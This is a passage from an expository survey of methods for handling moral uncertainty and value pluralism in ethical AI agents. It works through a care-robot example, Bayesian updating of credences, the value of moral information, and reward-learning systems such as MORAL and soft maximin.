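Ecoffet and Lehman reject another way to implement Proportional Say, in which the designer multiplies each theory's budget, instead of its votes, by its credence. Suppose a vote costs its own square, theories can vote only in favour of an option, and there is only one decision. With a credence of 0.6, utilitarianism can cast a vote of $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ for diverting the trolley. With a credence of 0.4, deontology can cast a vote of $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ for doing nothing. Diverting wins with 55% of the vote.

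The designer then learns that deontology has two versions, which both recommend doing nothing in the trolley case but differ elsewhere, and gives each a credence of 0.2. Together, they can cast $2\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.89$ votes for doing nothing, which now wins with 54% of the vote. The outcome has reversed even though her total credence in deontology is unchanged. This is a worked example, not a result from the training runs.

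Multiplying the votes themselves avoids the problem here, because 0.2 + 0.2 is still 0.4. Variance voting also gives the same result if the two versions have identical preferences everywhere. But if one version has much more at stake in other situations, its spread will be larger and its vote about the trolley weaker. Learning of the distinction could then change what the agent does about the trolley.

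A pluralist can make a similar mistake by listing one duty twice. Suppose the care robot gives wellbeing and autonomy equal weight, so reporting and keeping silent both total 5. Its designer then adds "respect for the patient's wishes" as a third component, with the same scores as autonomy, and gives each component a weight of one third. Reporting now totals about 3.3 and keeping silent about 6.7. If the new component is just another name for autonomy, the designer has counted autonomy twice.

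An uncertain designer who found that two names referred to one theory would divide her credence between them, because probabilities must sum to 1 across theories that can't both be true. Trade-off weights sum to 1 only by convention, and that convention doesn't imply that a new duty should take weight from autonomy rather than wellbeing. The pluralist has to decide whether the new duty is really the same as autonomy. It may not be, because two duties can apply to one act. If the robot promised the patient confidentiality, reporting her breaks a promise and overrides her wishes, and both should count against reporting her.

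It can be hard to tell which situation the designer is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the principle that we should respect friendship. Because "friendship" covers many different relationships, this could be one principle about one thing, one principle about several things, or several principles. Checking whether two components always have the same scores doesn't settle the matter, since distinct duties might coincide in every situation the robot meets.

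### Values that one view cannot compare

A pluralist may think that her own values sometimes can't be ranked. Tarsney gives the example of a person who feels obliged both to fight in her country's defence and to stay with a sick relative. She may be certain that both obligations are real and that neither outweighs the other. This differs from being undecided between two theories that have no common unit, because a single theory recognises both obligations and does not rank them.

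The small-improvement argument tests whether two options are exactly tied or stand in some other relation. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Suppose neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in accounting should make it the better career. But the better-paid accounting career may still not be better than skydiving, even though it is clearly better than the original accounting career. In that case, the original careers were not equally good, and neither was better.

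Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang argues instead that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument doesn't establish strict incomparability, because "better than" may be vague. There may be no sharp answer about which career is better, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

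None of these views fits a weighted sum with fixed weights. If wellbeing and autonomy each have a weight of 0.5, reporting and keeping silent both total 5, and the slightest improvement to either breaks the tie. A designer who thinks a small improvement wouldn't decide between them could use a range of weights and treat one option as better only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Suppose the weight on wellbeing ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the robot can improve reporting by arranging an earlier appointment, which raises its wellbeing score from 10 to 11. At a weight of 0.4, the improved report totals 4.4 and silence totals 6. At 0.6, the totals are 6.6 and 4. Neither option is better throughout the range, although the improved report always scores higher than the original one.

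The robot then needs some way to choose. If it treats unranked options as ties, it might plan to report with the early appointment, switch to keeping silent, and then switch to reporting without the appointment. Each switch is allowed, but the final plan is worse than the first. To prevent this, the robot would need to remember which options it had already given up.

The small-improvement test may give the same result for a designer who is undecided between the wellbeing and autonomy theories and has no exchange rate between them, since the early appointment might not settle her choice either. But each theory ranks the options clearly. If one of them is true, either reporting or keeping silent is better, and she could find out which by learning more about morality. A pluralist who is sure that the two values are incomparable has no better option to discover.

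Other philosophers use "incommensurable" for values that are easy to rank but don't trade off at a constant rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that James Griffin describes one value as "trumping" another if any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. A pluralist with a trumping value has no trouble deciding what to do, but she can't express her view with one set of finite weights for every possible situation.

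### Judging a choice in retrospect

In 2025, Kolker and colleagues published a planner for moral uncertainty that, unlike Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, never adds the scores of different theories. It ranks the theories instead of assigning them credences, and it builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection. Before acting, we imagine looking back from each possible outcome and ask whether what we knew at the time justified our decision.

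In one of the paper's examples, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it can later be criticised for missing the chance to save lives. That criticism doesn't apply if it researches the drug and fails, because the research was the more promising choice at the time.

The planner first finds every policy that no other policy dominates and lists the possible histories of each, the sequences of events that could follow from it. For each history, it constructs an argument that choosing the policy was right. An argument from another policy attacks this one if, on some moral theory, the other history turned out better and the other policy had better prospects to begin with. The attack is blocked if the policy under attack is better on a higher-ranked theory.

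Each policy then receives a score for non-acceptability,

$$N(\pi) = \sum_h P(h)\, n(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of history $h$ and $n(h)$ is the number of attacks on its argument. The planner chooses a policy with the lowest score. In the company example, the beauty product scores 1, because its only history faces one attack from the history in which the drug works, and the research scores 0.

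Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on an extended version of the case in which Hal needs his neighbour Carla's insulin. Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away, and in every ten minutes without insulin he has a 60% chance of dying, compared with 10% for Carla. Under one theory only Hal's welfare matters, and under another only Carla's. When the two theories had equal rank, the planner chose to steal the insulin, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. It also chose to steal when the theory favouring Hal ranked higher, but when the one favouring Carla ranked higher, Hal had to stay at home. Adding a theory that forbids stealing, with the same rank as the other two, raised the non-acceptability to 0.237 but didn't change the decision. In another test, which included a theory that permits stealing with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could.

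The planner needs no exchange rate because it compares histories and policies only within one theory. Multiplying all of the autonomy theory's scores by 1,000 wouldn't change the planner's choice, so a theory with enormous stakes can't outweigh the others. But the planner also ignores how large the differences between options are. Suppose it chooses for the care robot and ranks the wellbeing and autonomy theories equally. Reporting faces two attacks from the autonomy theory, since keeping silent and persuading both do better on autonomy. Keeping silent faces two attacks from the wellbeing theory. Persuading faces one attack from each theory, so all three options score 2.

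The result would be the same if persuading scored 9 on each theory instead of 4, although persuading would then be an excellent compromise. Whenever two equally ranked theories have no ties and chance plays no part, all the undominated options have the same score, because the more options beat a given option on one theory, the fewer beat it on the other. The planner then needs a further criterion, such as cost, to choose between them.

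Counting attacks also makes the planner's choice depend on how the designer counts theories. If she listed the autonomy theory twice with equal rank, reporting would face four attacks, persuading three and keeping silent two, so the robot would keep silent. With credences, she could prevent this by dividing the autonomy theory's share between the two copies, but a ranking has no shares to divide. A ranking also can't express a modest difference in confidence. A designer who finds the wellbeing theory slightly more likely than the autonomy theory has to either rank them equally or let the wellbeing theory block every attack on a policy it favors.

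## What new evidence should do to the weights

After the care robot has started work, its designer may meet an ethical argument that she can't answer. MacAskill and colleagues use the term "moral information" for anything that ought to change a person's confidence in some fundamental moral claim. It could be an argument, an intuition or an experience.

On the uncertainty reading, new moral evidence should change the weights because they depend on the designer's credences. If one of her theories is true and her inquiry succeeds, her credence in it should approach 1 and her credence in the other 0. A pluralist can also learn, for instance, that she has given autonomy too little weight. But her weights should settle at the correct trade-off, which might be 0.6 and 0.4, and further study shouldn't push them towards a single value unless it gives her a reason to doubt pluralism.

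### Updating a credence

Bayes' rule gives the credence that a person should have in theory $T_i$ after receiving evidence $E$:

$$P(T_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T_i)\,P(T_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid T_j)\,P(T_j)}$$

Here $P(T_i)$ is her credence beforehand, and $P(E \mid T_i)$ is how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true. Suppose the designer starts with a credence of 0.7 in the wellbeing theory and 0.3 in the autonomy theory. She asks an ethics panel which is right, and she thinks the panel has an 80% chance of answering correctly whichever theory is true. If the panel sides with autonomy, her credence in the autonomy theory becomes

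$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63.$$

The expected choice-worthiness of reporting the patient falls from 7 to 3.7, and that of keeping silent rises from 3 to 6.3, so the robot should now keep silent.

The designer could not have predicted the direction of this change. Before she asked, there was a 38% chance that the panel would raise her credence in the autonomy theory to 0.63 and a 62% chance that it would lower it to about 0.10. Weighted by those chances, the two values average about 0.3, where she started. She can expect a long inquiry to leave her confident of one theory, but she can't say in advance which one. The inquiry must also bring in new evidence, since ten panels relying on the same textbook tell her little more than one panel would.

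Evidence against a theory should also count in every later choice, unlike the adjustments that Szabo and Modgil make for context. They would lower the credence in a rule-based theory when a situation is new, as when an ambulance has to enter a park closed to vehicles. If the ambulance case shows that the theory is mistaken about rules, the designer should trust the theory less from then on, even in ordinary cases. If it shows only that somebody wrote a rule badly, she should correct the rule and leave her credence in the theory unchanged.

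### What it is worth to find out first

At even credence, reporting and keeping silent each have an expected choice-worthiness of 5 and persuading has 4, so the robot can expect 5 if it acts now. If it could first learn which theory is true, it would report the patient under the wellbeing theory and keep silent under the autonomy theory, scoring 10 either way. The information is therefore worth 10 − 5 = 5. The robot should wait for the answer if waiting reduces choice-worthiness by less than 5, for instance through harm from the missed dose.

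MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information with the standard method for factual information. They take the expected choice-worthiness of the decision a person would make with the information and subtract that of the decision she would make without it.

A pluralist who gives wellbeing and autonomy equal weight would also score reporting and keeping silent at 5 each. But she gains nothing by asking which of the two single-value theories is true, because she already believes that neither is. A medical board that is unsure of the weights would benefit from learning them. Suppose, as before, the board is evenly divided between weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, with wellbeing first. Its best choice now is to report, with an expected score of 6. If it learned that the first weights were right, it would report and score 9. If it learned that the second were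 right, it would keep silent and score 7. The average is 8, so learning the right weights would raise its expected score by 2.

| Who is choosing | What they could learn | Best expected score now | Expected score after learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer with even credences | Which theory is true | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Pluralist sure of equal weights | Which theory is true | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Board unsure of the weights | Which weights are right | 6 | 8 | 2 |

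If the first two designers' robots can wait for an answer but lose 2 units by waiting, the uncertain designer's robot should wait, because 10 − 2 is more than 5, but the pluralist's should not.

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a student is unsure how much weight to give benefits to her family relative to benefits to strangers. As a lawyer she could make life 30% better for 22 members of her family, and as an aid worker she could save 100 strangers. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter 100 times as much, and otherwise thinks the two matter equally. A legal career then has an expected value of 660 units and aid work 595. There is a 5% chance that studying ethics would show her that the two matter equally, and switching careers would then gain 9,340 units. Learning the answer is therefore worth 0.05 × 9,340 = 467 units, enough to justify spending up to 16 years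 of a 40-year career on it, though she might learn most of what she needs in much less time.

### Evidence that is only partly reliable

No amount of study will make the designer certain of a contested theory. If she starts with even credences and consults the panel that is right 80% of the time, its answer will raise one credence to 0.8 and the robot's expected score to 8. That is a gain of 3, compared with the 5 she would gain from learning the truth.

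An opinion is worth seeking only if it could change the choice. If she starts with a credence of 0.9 in the wellbeing theory and the panel sides with autonomy, her credence in the autonomy theory rises only from 0.1 to about 0.31. The robot should report the patient whatever the panel concludes, so she has no reason to ask the panel.

MacAskill and colleagues show how sharply the value can depend on reliability. In their example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give either to a malaria charity, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, or to a campaign to keep hens out of cages. She has a credence of 0.01 that better conditions for hens matter at all. If they do, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million years of healthy life. Its expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should fund the malaria charity.

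She could first find out whether most philosophers think hens matter. If they do, and she thinks the majority is right 90% of the time, her credence that hens matter should rise from 1% to 8.3%, which is enough to change the grant.

| How often the majority is right | What its opinion is worth to her |
|---|---|
| Always | $3.7 million |
| 90% of the time | $2.3 million |
| 75% of the time | $0.3 million |
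| 70% of the time | Nothing |

These figures depend on the assumption that a year of human life is worth the same whether or not hens matter, so the two-envelopes problem can affect the value of information as well as the choice.

It is hard to know which row applies, because nobody has a list of correct ethical answers to check against. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people use how often study has changed their minds in the past to estimate how likely it is to do so again. But, as Tarsney pointed out to them, frequent changes of mind may show that a person is too easily impressed by new arguments. They accept that this happens, but reply that self-interest and conformity also make people change their minds too little. The designer can still do the calculation for several levels of reliability, and if the result favors asking the panel at every level, she doesn't need to know the exact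 figure.

### How an agent can erase a real value

Now suppose the robot learns by watching a pluralist nurse whose moral judgement its designer trusts. In 100 dilemmas, she sides with wellbeing 60 times and with autonomy 40 times, depending on which is more at stake. But the robot considers just two hypotheses, that only wellbeing matters or that only autonomy does. It assumes the nurse follows the true theory 80% of the time and makes a mistake the other 20%.

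Each time she sides with wellbeing, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the wellbeing theory by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each time she sides with autonomy, it divides them by 4. If the robot starts with even odds, it ends with odds of

$$\frac{0.8^{60} \times 0.2^{40}}{0.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40}} = 4^{60-40} = 4^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12},$$

or about a trillion to one. The robot now counts 40 sound judgements as mistakes and overrides patients' wishes unless roughly a trillion times as much is at stake for autonomy. In effect, it has erased a real value.

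The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule divides all of the robot's credence between the two theories on its list, and although both are false, the one that fits slightly better gets nearly all of it. More data makes this worse, because the odds depend on the difference between the two counts, not their ratio. If the nurse sided with wellbeing 510 times in 1,000, the odds would again be $4^{20}$, even though she would have treated the two values almost equally.

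A designer who checked the robot's assumptions could see that something was wrong. If the wellbeing theory were true and the nurse erred 20% of the time, she would have sided with autonomy about 20 times. The chance of her doing so 40 times or more is about four in a million. Bayes' rule alone doesn't reveal this, because it only compares the listed theories with each other.

The remedy is to include pluralism among the robot's hypotheses. Suppose the robot starts with a credence of 0.01 that the nurse responds to both values, and divides the rest evenly between the two single-value theories. It has no idea how often a pluralist would side with wellbeing, so it treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Her record is about 4,300 times as probable on the pluralist hypothesis as on the wellbeing theory, so the robot's credence in pluralism rises to about 0.99. The robot still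 has to learn the weights, so the two-level model assigns a credence to each set of weights as well as to each single-value theory.

### How fixed weights can preserve a refuted theory

The opposite mistake is to store a credence as if it were a permanent trade-off weight. Suppose the designer was evenly divided between the two theories when she built the robot, so she gave each component a weight of 0.5. Since then, an argument has lowered her credence in the autonomy theory to 0.01. The robot meets a patient for whom reporting scores 10 on the wellbeing theory and keeping silent scores 12 on the autonomy theory. The robot still uses the old weights, which give silence 6 and reporting 5, so it sacrifices the patient's health for a theory its designer has almost completely rejected. Her current credences would give reporting 9.9 and silence 0.12.

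Keeping a fixed weight on a rejected theory could do great harm if the theory is a bad one. MacAskill and colleagues point out that false moral views about which groups matter helped to sustain slavery and the subjection of women. A machine with a fixed weight on such a view would keep applying it after everyone had abandoned it.

A pluralist has good reason to protect her weights from this kind of revision. Autonomy matters as much as it did before, even if her robot hasn't faced a conflict involving it for a year or wellbeing has prevailed in every recent conflict. She should change autonomy's weight only if she gets evidence about how much autonomy matters.

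### Changing credences without retraining

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) held credences fixed in their formal model, but they also trained agents whose credences a designer can change later. The best policy depends on the credences, so changing them would normally require retraining. To avoid this, they gave the agent the credences as an input alongside the state of the environment, and trained it in simulation under a wide variety of credences. The designer can then enter new credences, and the agent acts on them immediately.

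In variance voting, the spread of each theory's scores changes when the credences change, so Ecoffet and Lehman trained a second model to predict the spread from the credences.

This makes it possible to update a stored credence, but somebody still has to work out the new one. Ecoffet and Lehman leave it to future research to build agents that revise their own credences from experience. Their agents also have no reason to look for moral information. Credences stay constant during each training run, so an agent that paused to consult a panel would lose time and learn nothing. To give the care robot a reason to ask, the designer would have to make its credences part of the state and let the panel's answers change them. Asking would then have its own expected return, like any other action.

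Agents that store a priority order instead of numbers learn differently. In Kolker and colleagues' planner, stakeholders rank the theories, so Bayes' rule has no probabilities to update. Several weak arguments for a theory would make no difference unless someone moved it up the ranking. The delivery robot in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* at first chooses at random between carrying out a rescue and not pushing someone off the bridge. Once its judge corrects it in favour of rescue, it ranks rescue higher in all later situations with the same morally relevant facts. The correction doesn't erase the duty not to push people, which still applies whenever no rescue is needed. But a single correction fixes the ranking for those situations, with no allowance for the chance that the judge was wrong.

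### Learning weights from demonstrations and comparisons

Designers can also let an agent learn trade-off weights from people. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) does this in two stages. In the first, each expert demonstrates how to behave, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function that would explain that expert's demonstrations. Each function becomes one component of the vector, and the designer can add another for the agent's main task.

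In the second stage, the agent learns the weights. It begins by treating a wide range of non-negative weights as equally likely and trains on their average. From time to time it shows an expert two of its own runs and asks which is better. It assumes that the expert is more likely to prefer the run with the higher weighted total. If $\mathbf{r}(\tau)$ is the vector of total rewards from run $\tau$, the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

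$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(\tau_1)}}{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(\tau_1)} + e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(\tau_2)}}.$$

After each answer, the agent applies Bayes' rule to the weights and resumes training with the new average.

MORAL uses the same rule that eliminated autonomy for the robot watching the nurse, but its hypotheses are sets of weights. Suppose silence always scores 10 for autonomy, and the nurse prefers reporting when it scores 10 for wellbeing but prefers silence when reporting scores only 4. With weights of 0.6 on wellbeing and 0.4 on autonomy, the probabilities of these two answers are 0.88 and 0.83. With all the weight on wellbeing, the first answer is almost certain, but the second has a probability of only 0.018. The two answers together are about 41 times as probable under the mixed weights, so choosing each value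 once is now evidence that both matter.

Peschl and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with six lost people and a fire. The agent had 75 steps in which to lead people to safety or use a fire extinguisher. A program answered the agent's queries by always choosing the run that saved more people, using time spent on the fire to break ties. They compared the method with an earlier one that learns a single reward from comparisons.

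| Method | Comparisons used | People saved, out of 6 | Steps spent fighting the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40 |
| Single learned reward | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12 |

The difference in the number of comparisons overstates MORAL's advantage, because MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of how to save people and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire. Still, the agent trained on the single reward did much worse at fighting the fire, and Peschl and colleagues suggest that it may have forgotten about that goal as it learned to save more people.

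To choose a question, the agent looks for two runs that the expert seems equally likely to prefer, given the agent's current beliefs about the weights. In a second test, with parcels to deliver, people to help and tiles to clean, this method matched the requested priorities better than random questions did. But it doesn't always pick the question with the highest value of information. If two runs had identical rewards, the expert's answer would be unpredictable but would teach the agent nothing about the weights.

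Changing the weights can only rebalance the rewards learned from demonstrations. Both experts in the second test avoided breaking vases. When a program answered every query in favour of the run that broke more vases, the agent still broke fewer as training went on, because no non-negative combination of the two rewards favoured breaking them. Peschl and colleagues see this as protection against malicious answers, but note that it works only if every learned reward is safe. The same limit would stop an honest critic from correcting a mistake that the experts share. All the answers in these tests came from programs. When 10% of them were random, the agent's behaviour moved noticeably further from the requested priorities.

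### People with different weights, and people who change

More recent work also tries to learn what the values mean to people. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward for each named value and then a person's weights on those values. They treat values as several sources of good, as a pluralist would. One of their two simulated tests involves choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The values in this test are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn. For example, if the quickest route is nearly always the cheapest, a driver's choices don't show whether she cares about time or money.

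*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. It assumes that people in a society largely agree about what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. Each person compares pairs of runs, judging which run does better on a particular value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences, then adjusts the rewards and weights to fit the answers, and repeats both steps. It also trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, so the same network can act for any group.

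In a simulated fire with 15 artificial people who held five different sets of weights, the learned groups predicted 97% of each person's overall preferences on average, compared with 92% for an earlier method. The algorithm usually found four groups instead of five. In a second simulation, with 28 artificial people and a car that had to balance safety, comfort and achievement, the learned groups predicted 91% of each person's overall preferences on average.

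The formula keeps every weight above 0, so the algorithm can give a value very little weight for a group but never remove it. The algorithm also keeps a separate set of weights for each group. An agent that instead treated the groups' views as rival theories and applied Bayes' rule to everyone's answers together could end up nearly certain that the largest group's weights were correct, much as the robot did with the nurse.

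Real people, unlike simulated ones, may not have fixed weights. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They did so most often when several considerations conflicted, which is when an agent most needs to know the weights.

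Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations over time. Keswani and colleagues argue that an agent should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or lapses of attention, but it often can't distinguish the two from choices alone. A participant who stops taking violent crimes into account may have concluded that a patient's past shouldn't affect their medical care, or she may have stopped reading the whole list. An algorithm that gave priority to her latest answers would lower the weight on past crimes in both cases. On the pluralist reading, lowering it in the second case would be the drift towards fewer values that new evidence should not cause. The researchers asked people who finished all five sessions how they had decided, but only at the end. An agent that asked as soon as the answers changed would be more likely to find out whether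 the participant had a reason.

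## How published systems mix the two readings

Several papers on ethical rewards give the weights more than one meaning, occasionally within a single paragraph. A designer needs to know what her agent's weights stand for before she can tell whether a new argument or a new survey should change them.

### From several factors to several frameworks

*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew et al., 2018) pointed out that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks other researchers had proposed for constraining AI systems all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. Someone who accepts just one framework therefore still needs a reward vector. Its components are things that matter within that framework, as on the pluralist reading.

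A designer could instead make each component a whole ethical framework and have the agent look for the best compromise when the frameworks disagree. If the frameworks are rival accounts of right and wrong, each component holds one theory's verdict, and overlap between components means something different. Suppose three frameworks, each with a weight of one third, all penalise injuries, but only one penalises lying. An injury then lowers three components and a lie lowers one. This is correct on the uncertainty reading, because injuries matter whichever framework is true. A pluralist using the same vector would count injuries three times just because three frameworks penalise them.

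The search for a compromise also needs a different defence under the uncertainty reading. A pluralist can say that a compromise secures some of each value, but an uncertain designer should want one only if it is a good bet, and persuading the patient was not a good bet. Legal frameworks fit the uncertainty reading badly because a designer can be certain that a law is in force and still doubt that it is just, so it is unclear which claim a credence in the law would apply to.

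In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) cite the 2018 paper for the claim that aligning an AI system with any one of the many ethical, legal and safety frameworks isn't enough. This shifts the emphasis from the 2018 paper's several factors within each framework to the number of frameworks. They add that philosophers disagree about morality, which is a reason for uncertainty, and that people's moral intuitions conflict, which may mean that people recognise more than one value.

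### One formula with three justifications

Smith and colleagues say they model distinct human values as separate objectives. But in their design principles, each objective represents a moral system with "some non-zero probability of being correct", and the agent should avoid a very bad result on any of them. They then suggest that each objective could represent one person's preferences, so balancing the objectives would be a way to treat people fairly. This short paper uses the same formulas for all three readings.

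These formulas transform the value $x$ of each component before adding the results together. The most successful one, SFELLA (short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion"), treats gains and losses differently:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(cx + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-cx} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The scaling factor $c$ can differ between components. If $c = 1$, a gain of 10 adds about 2.4 to the total and a loss of 10 subtracts about 22,000. For the care robot, reporting and keeping silent each score $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$, and persuading scores $2 \ln 5 \approx 3.2$, so the robot should persuade the patient.

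A pluralist could accept this formula if she thought that gains in one value can rarely make up for a serious loss in another. She would need to be careful about chance, though, because Smith and colleagues apply the formula to expected future rewards. A coin toss between reporting and keeping silent would therefore score $2 \ln 6 \approx 3.6$, more than persuading. On the disagreement reading, the formula expresses the idea that nobody should end up very badly off.

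The formula is much harder to defend on the uncertainty reading. Smith and colleagues mention the probability that each moral system is correct, but the formula has no term for it, so a very implausible theory counts as much as a plausible one. The formula is meant to be cautious, but even if each transformed score were multiplied by a credence, almost any theory could still veto an action. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 scored an action at −10, it would contribute about −22 to the total. A theory with a credence of 0.999 could outweigh that only if it scored the same action at about 3.8 billion. Under expected choice-worthiness, a score of just over 0.01 would be enough.

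The choice of zero point also affects what the agent should do. Smith and colleagues want doing nothing to have a value of 0, so that the agent can tell whether an action is better than no action. In Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley case with five people on the track, diverting the trolley then scores 4 on utilitarianism and −1 on deontology, for a total of $\ln 5 + (1 - e) \approx -0.11$, so the agent should do nothing. If 0 instead means that nobody is harmed, diverting scores −1 on both theories, for a total of about −3.4. Doing nothing scores −5 on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology, for a total of about −147, so the agent should divert the trolley. A designer who treats inaction as neutral therefore sides with deontology on one of the main questions that divide the two theories.

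### What the soft-maximin experiments tested

In the experiments, the agent receives one reward for performance on its task and another for alignment, which here means avoiding unwanted side effects. The experiments involve no moral theories or people. In one of four small environments, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it holds two at once. A dropped bottle breaks, and the agent can't undo the damage.

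Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA and three other formulas with an existing method that first aims for a set level of alignment and only then maximises performance. The best new formula and the existing method did almost equally well after 5,000 practice runs, so the comparison uses their average scores while learning. They also multiplied or divided one reward by 10 or 100 to test how sensitive each method was to scale. The table shows some results for the breakable bottles, where higher scores are better.

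| Change to the rewards | SFELLA | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.57 | 2.55 |
| Performance reward multiplied by 100 | 5.38 | 2.04 |
| Alignment reward multiplied by 100 | −4.33 | −0.21 |

SFELLA did well in a wider range of conditions than the other methods, but no method was clearly best. With unchanged rewards, it was slightly better than the existing method at pushing a box out of the way (11.06 against 10.91) and slightly worse in an environment where the agent had to close doors behind it (4.31 against 4.51).

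The last row of the table is a problem mainly for the uncertainty reading. If two theories have no common unit, a designer can't know whether she has made one theory's scores 100 times too large. The scoring method is also an odd choice for a paper about non-linear formulas, because it is a weighted sum in which one unit of alignment counts as much as 10 to 50 units of performance.

The three researchers published a longer study of soft maximin in 2023. In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues cited it as an example of balancing two conflicting values, performance and safety. That description fits the experiments better than the talk of moral systems does.

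Smith and colleagues also worry that an agent with many objectives may never act, because every action will do badly on at least one of them. They propose that the agent ask a human mentor for help when the formula rules out an action that a plain weighted sum would have chosen and no other usable plan is available. On the pluralist reading, the agent should ask whether the loss is acceptable, while on the moral uncertainty reading it should ask for evidence about whether the theory that counts against the action is true. If the objectives represent people, the agent might have to ask the person who stands to lose.

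### People as components

Vamplew and colleagues (2024) include the disagreement reading as a distinct part of their formalism. They use the term "jury-pluralism" for an agent's ability to consider differing preferences among the people it affects. This requires a reward vector that covers everything any of these people considers relevant, and a choice of policy that reflects all their interests. In the simplest version, each component of the vector represents one person. A single formula fixed in advance might represent only the average person and neglect minorities, so Vamplew and colleagues consider formulas designed to be fair.

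One of these, the generalised Gini function, sorts people's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest score the largest weight. Another, the Nash social welfare function, multiplies the $d$ scores together and takes the $d$th root. Suppose the care robot's two components stand for the patient's daughter and the patient. In the table below, the Gini function gives the lower score a weight of 0.7 and the higher score a weight of 0.3.

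| Option | Scores (daughter, patient) | Gini | Nash | Gini, daughter's scores doubled | Nash, daughter's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10, 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Keep silent | 0, 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Persuade | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

The Gini weight of 0.7 goes to whoever is worse off, which is the patient if the robot reports and the daughter if it keeps silent, so the Gini weights are neither credences nor trade-off weights.

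Doubling the daughter's scores changes the best action under the Gini function from persuading to reporting, but doesn't change the best action under the Nash function. This makes the Nash function attractive when nobody knows how to compare one person's scores with another's. But its result depends on where each person's zero is. If we add 10 to all the original scores, reporting gets $\sqrt{20 \times 10} \approx 14.1$ and persuading gets 14, so the robot should report instead.

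In Vamplew and colleagues' combined scheme, the components are values, and each person has a separate formula for combining them. Suppose the daughter gives wellbeing a weight of 0.9 and autonomy 0.1, while the patient gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Reporting is then worth 9 to the daughter and 2 to the patient, keeping silent is worth 1 to the daughter and 8 to the patient, and persuading is worth 4 to each. With the same Gini weights as before, reporting scores $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 9 = 4.1$, keeping silent scores 3.1 and persuading scores 4. With one component for each person, the robot would have chosen persuading. It should now report, because both people care at least a little about both values.

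This design keeps the two readings separate. The components are plural values, each person's weights represent her view of the trade-off, and the outer formula represents a view about fairness. In 2024, Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that worked this way. The 2026 system by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues comes close, since it learns shared values and separate weights for each group. However, it can act for each group separately instead of finding one policy for everybody. A component for each person would also be difficult for current methods, most of which are efficient only with about two to four objectives.

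In some of the language-model research that Vamplew and colleagues review, the rewards almost certainly represent several values rather than rival moral theories. One system adjusts a model's answers using 19 objectives, including honesty, safety and verbosity, and nobody is likely to give credence to a moral theory on which only verbosity matters.

### Why a share of the population is neither a credence nor a trade-off weight

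The disagreement reading is harder to separate from the uncertainty reading when the weights come from a survey. Ecoffet and Lehman allow credences to come from either the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. They suggest picturing a theory's credence as the share of an imagined electorate that favours it, where every voter has the same voting budget.

The electorate is a harmless way to picture the arithmetic. But if the credences come from a survey, the voters are real people who, unlike theories, may have a right to an equal say in decisions they must live with.

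Suppose a survey of 100 people finds 55 who endorse the wellbeing theory and 45 who endorse the autonomy theory. Whether the designer should have a credence of 0.55 in the wellbeing theory depends on how reliable the respondents are. If each of them had a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, Bayes' rule would move her from even odds to

$$\frac{0.6^{55} \times 0.4^{45}}{0.4^{55} \times 0.6^{45}} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

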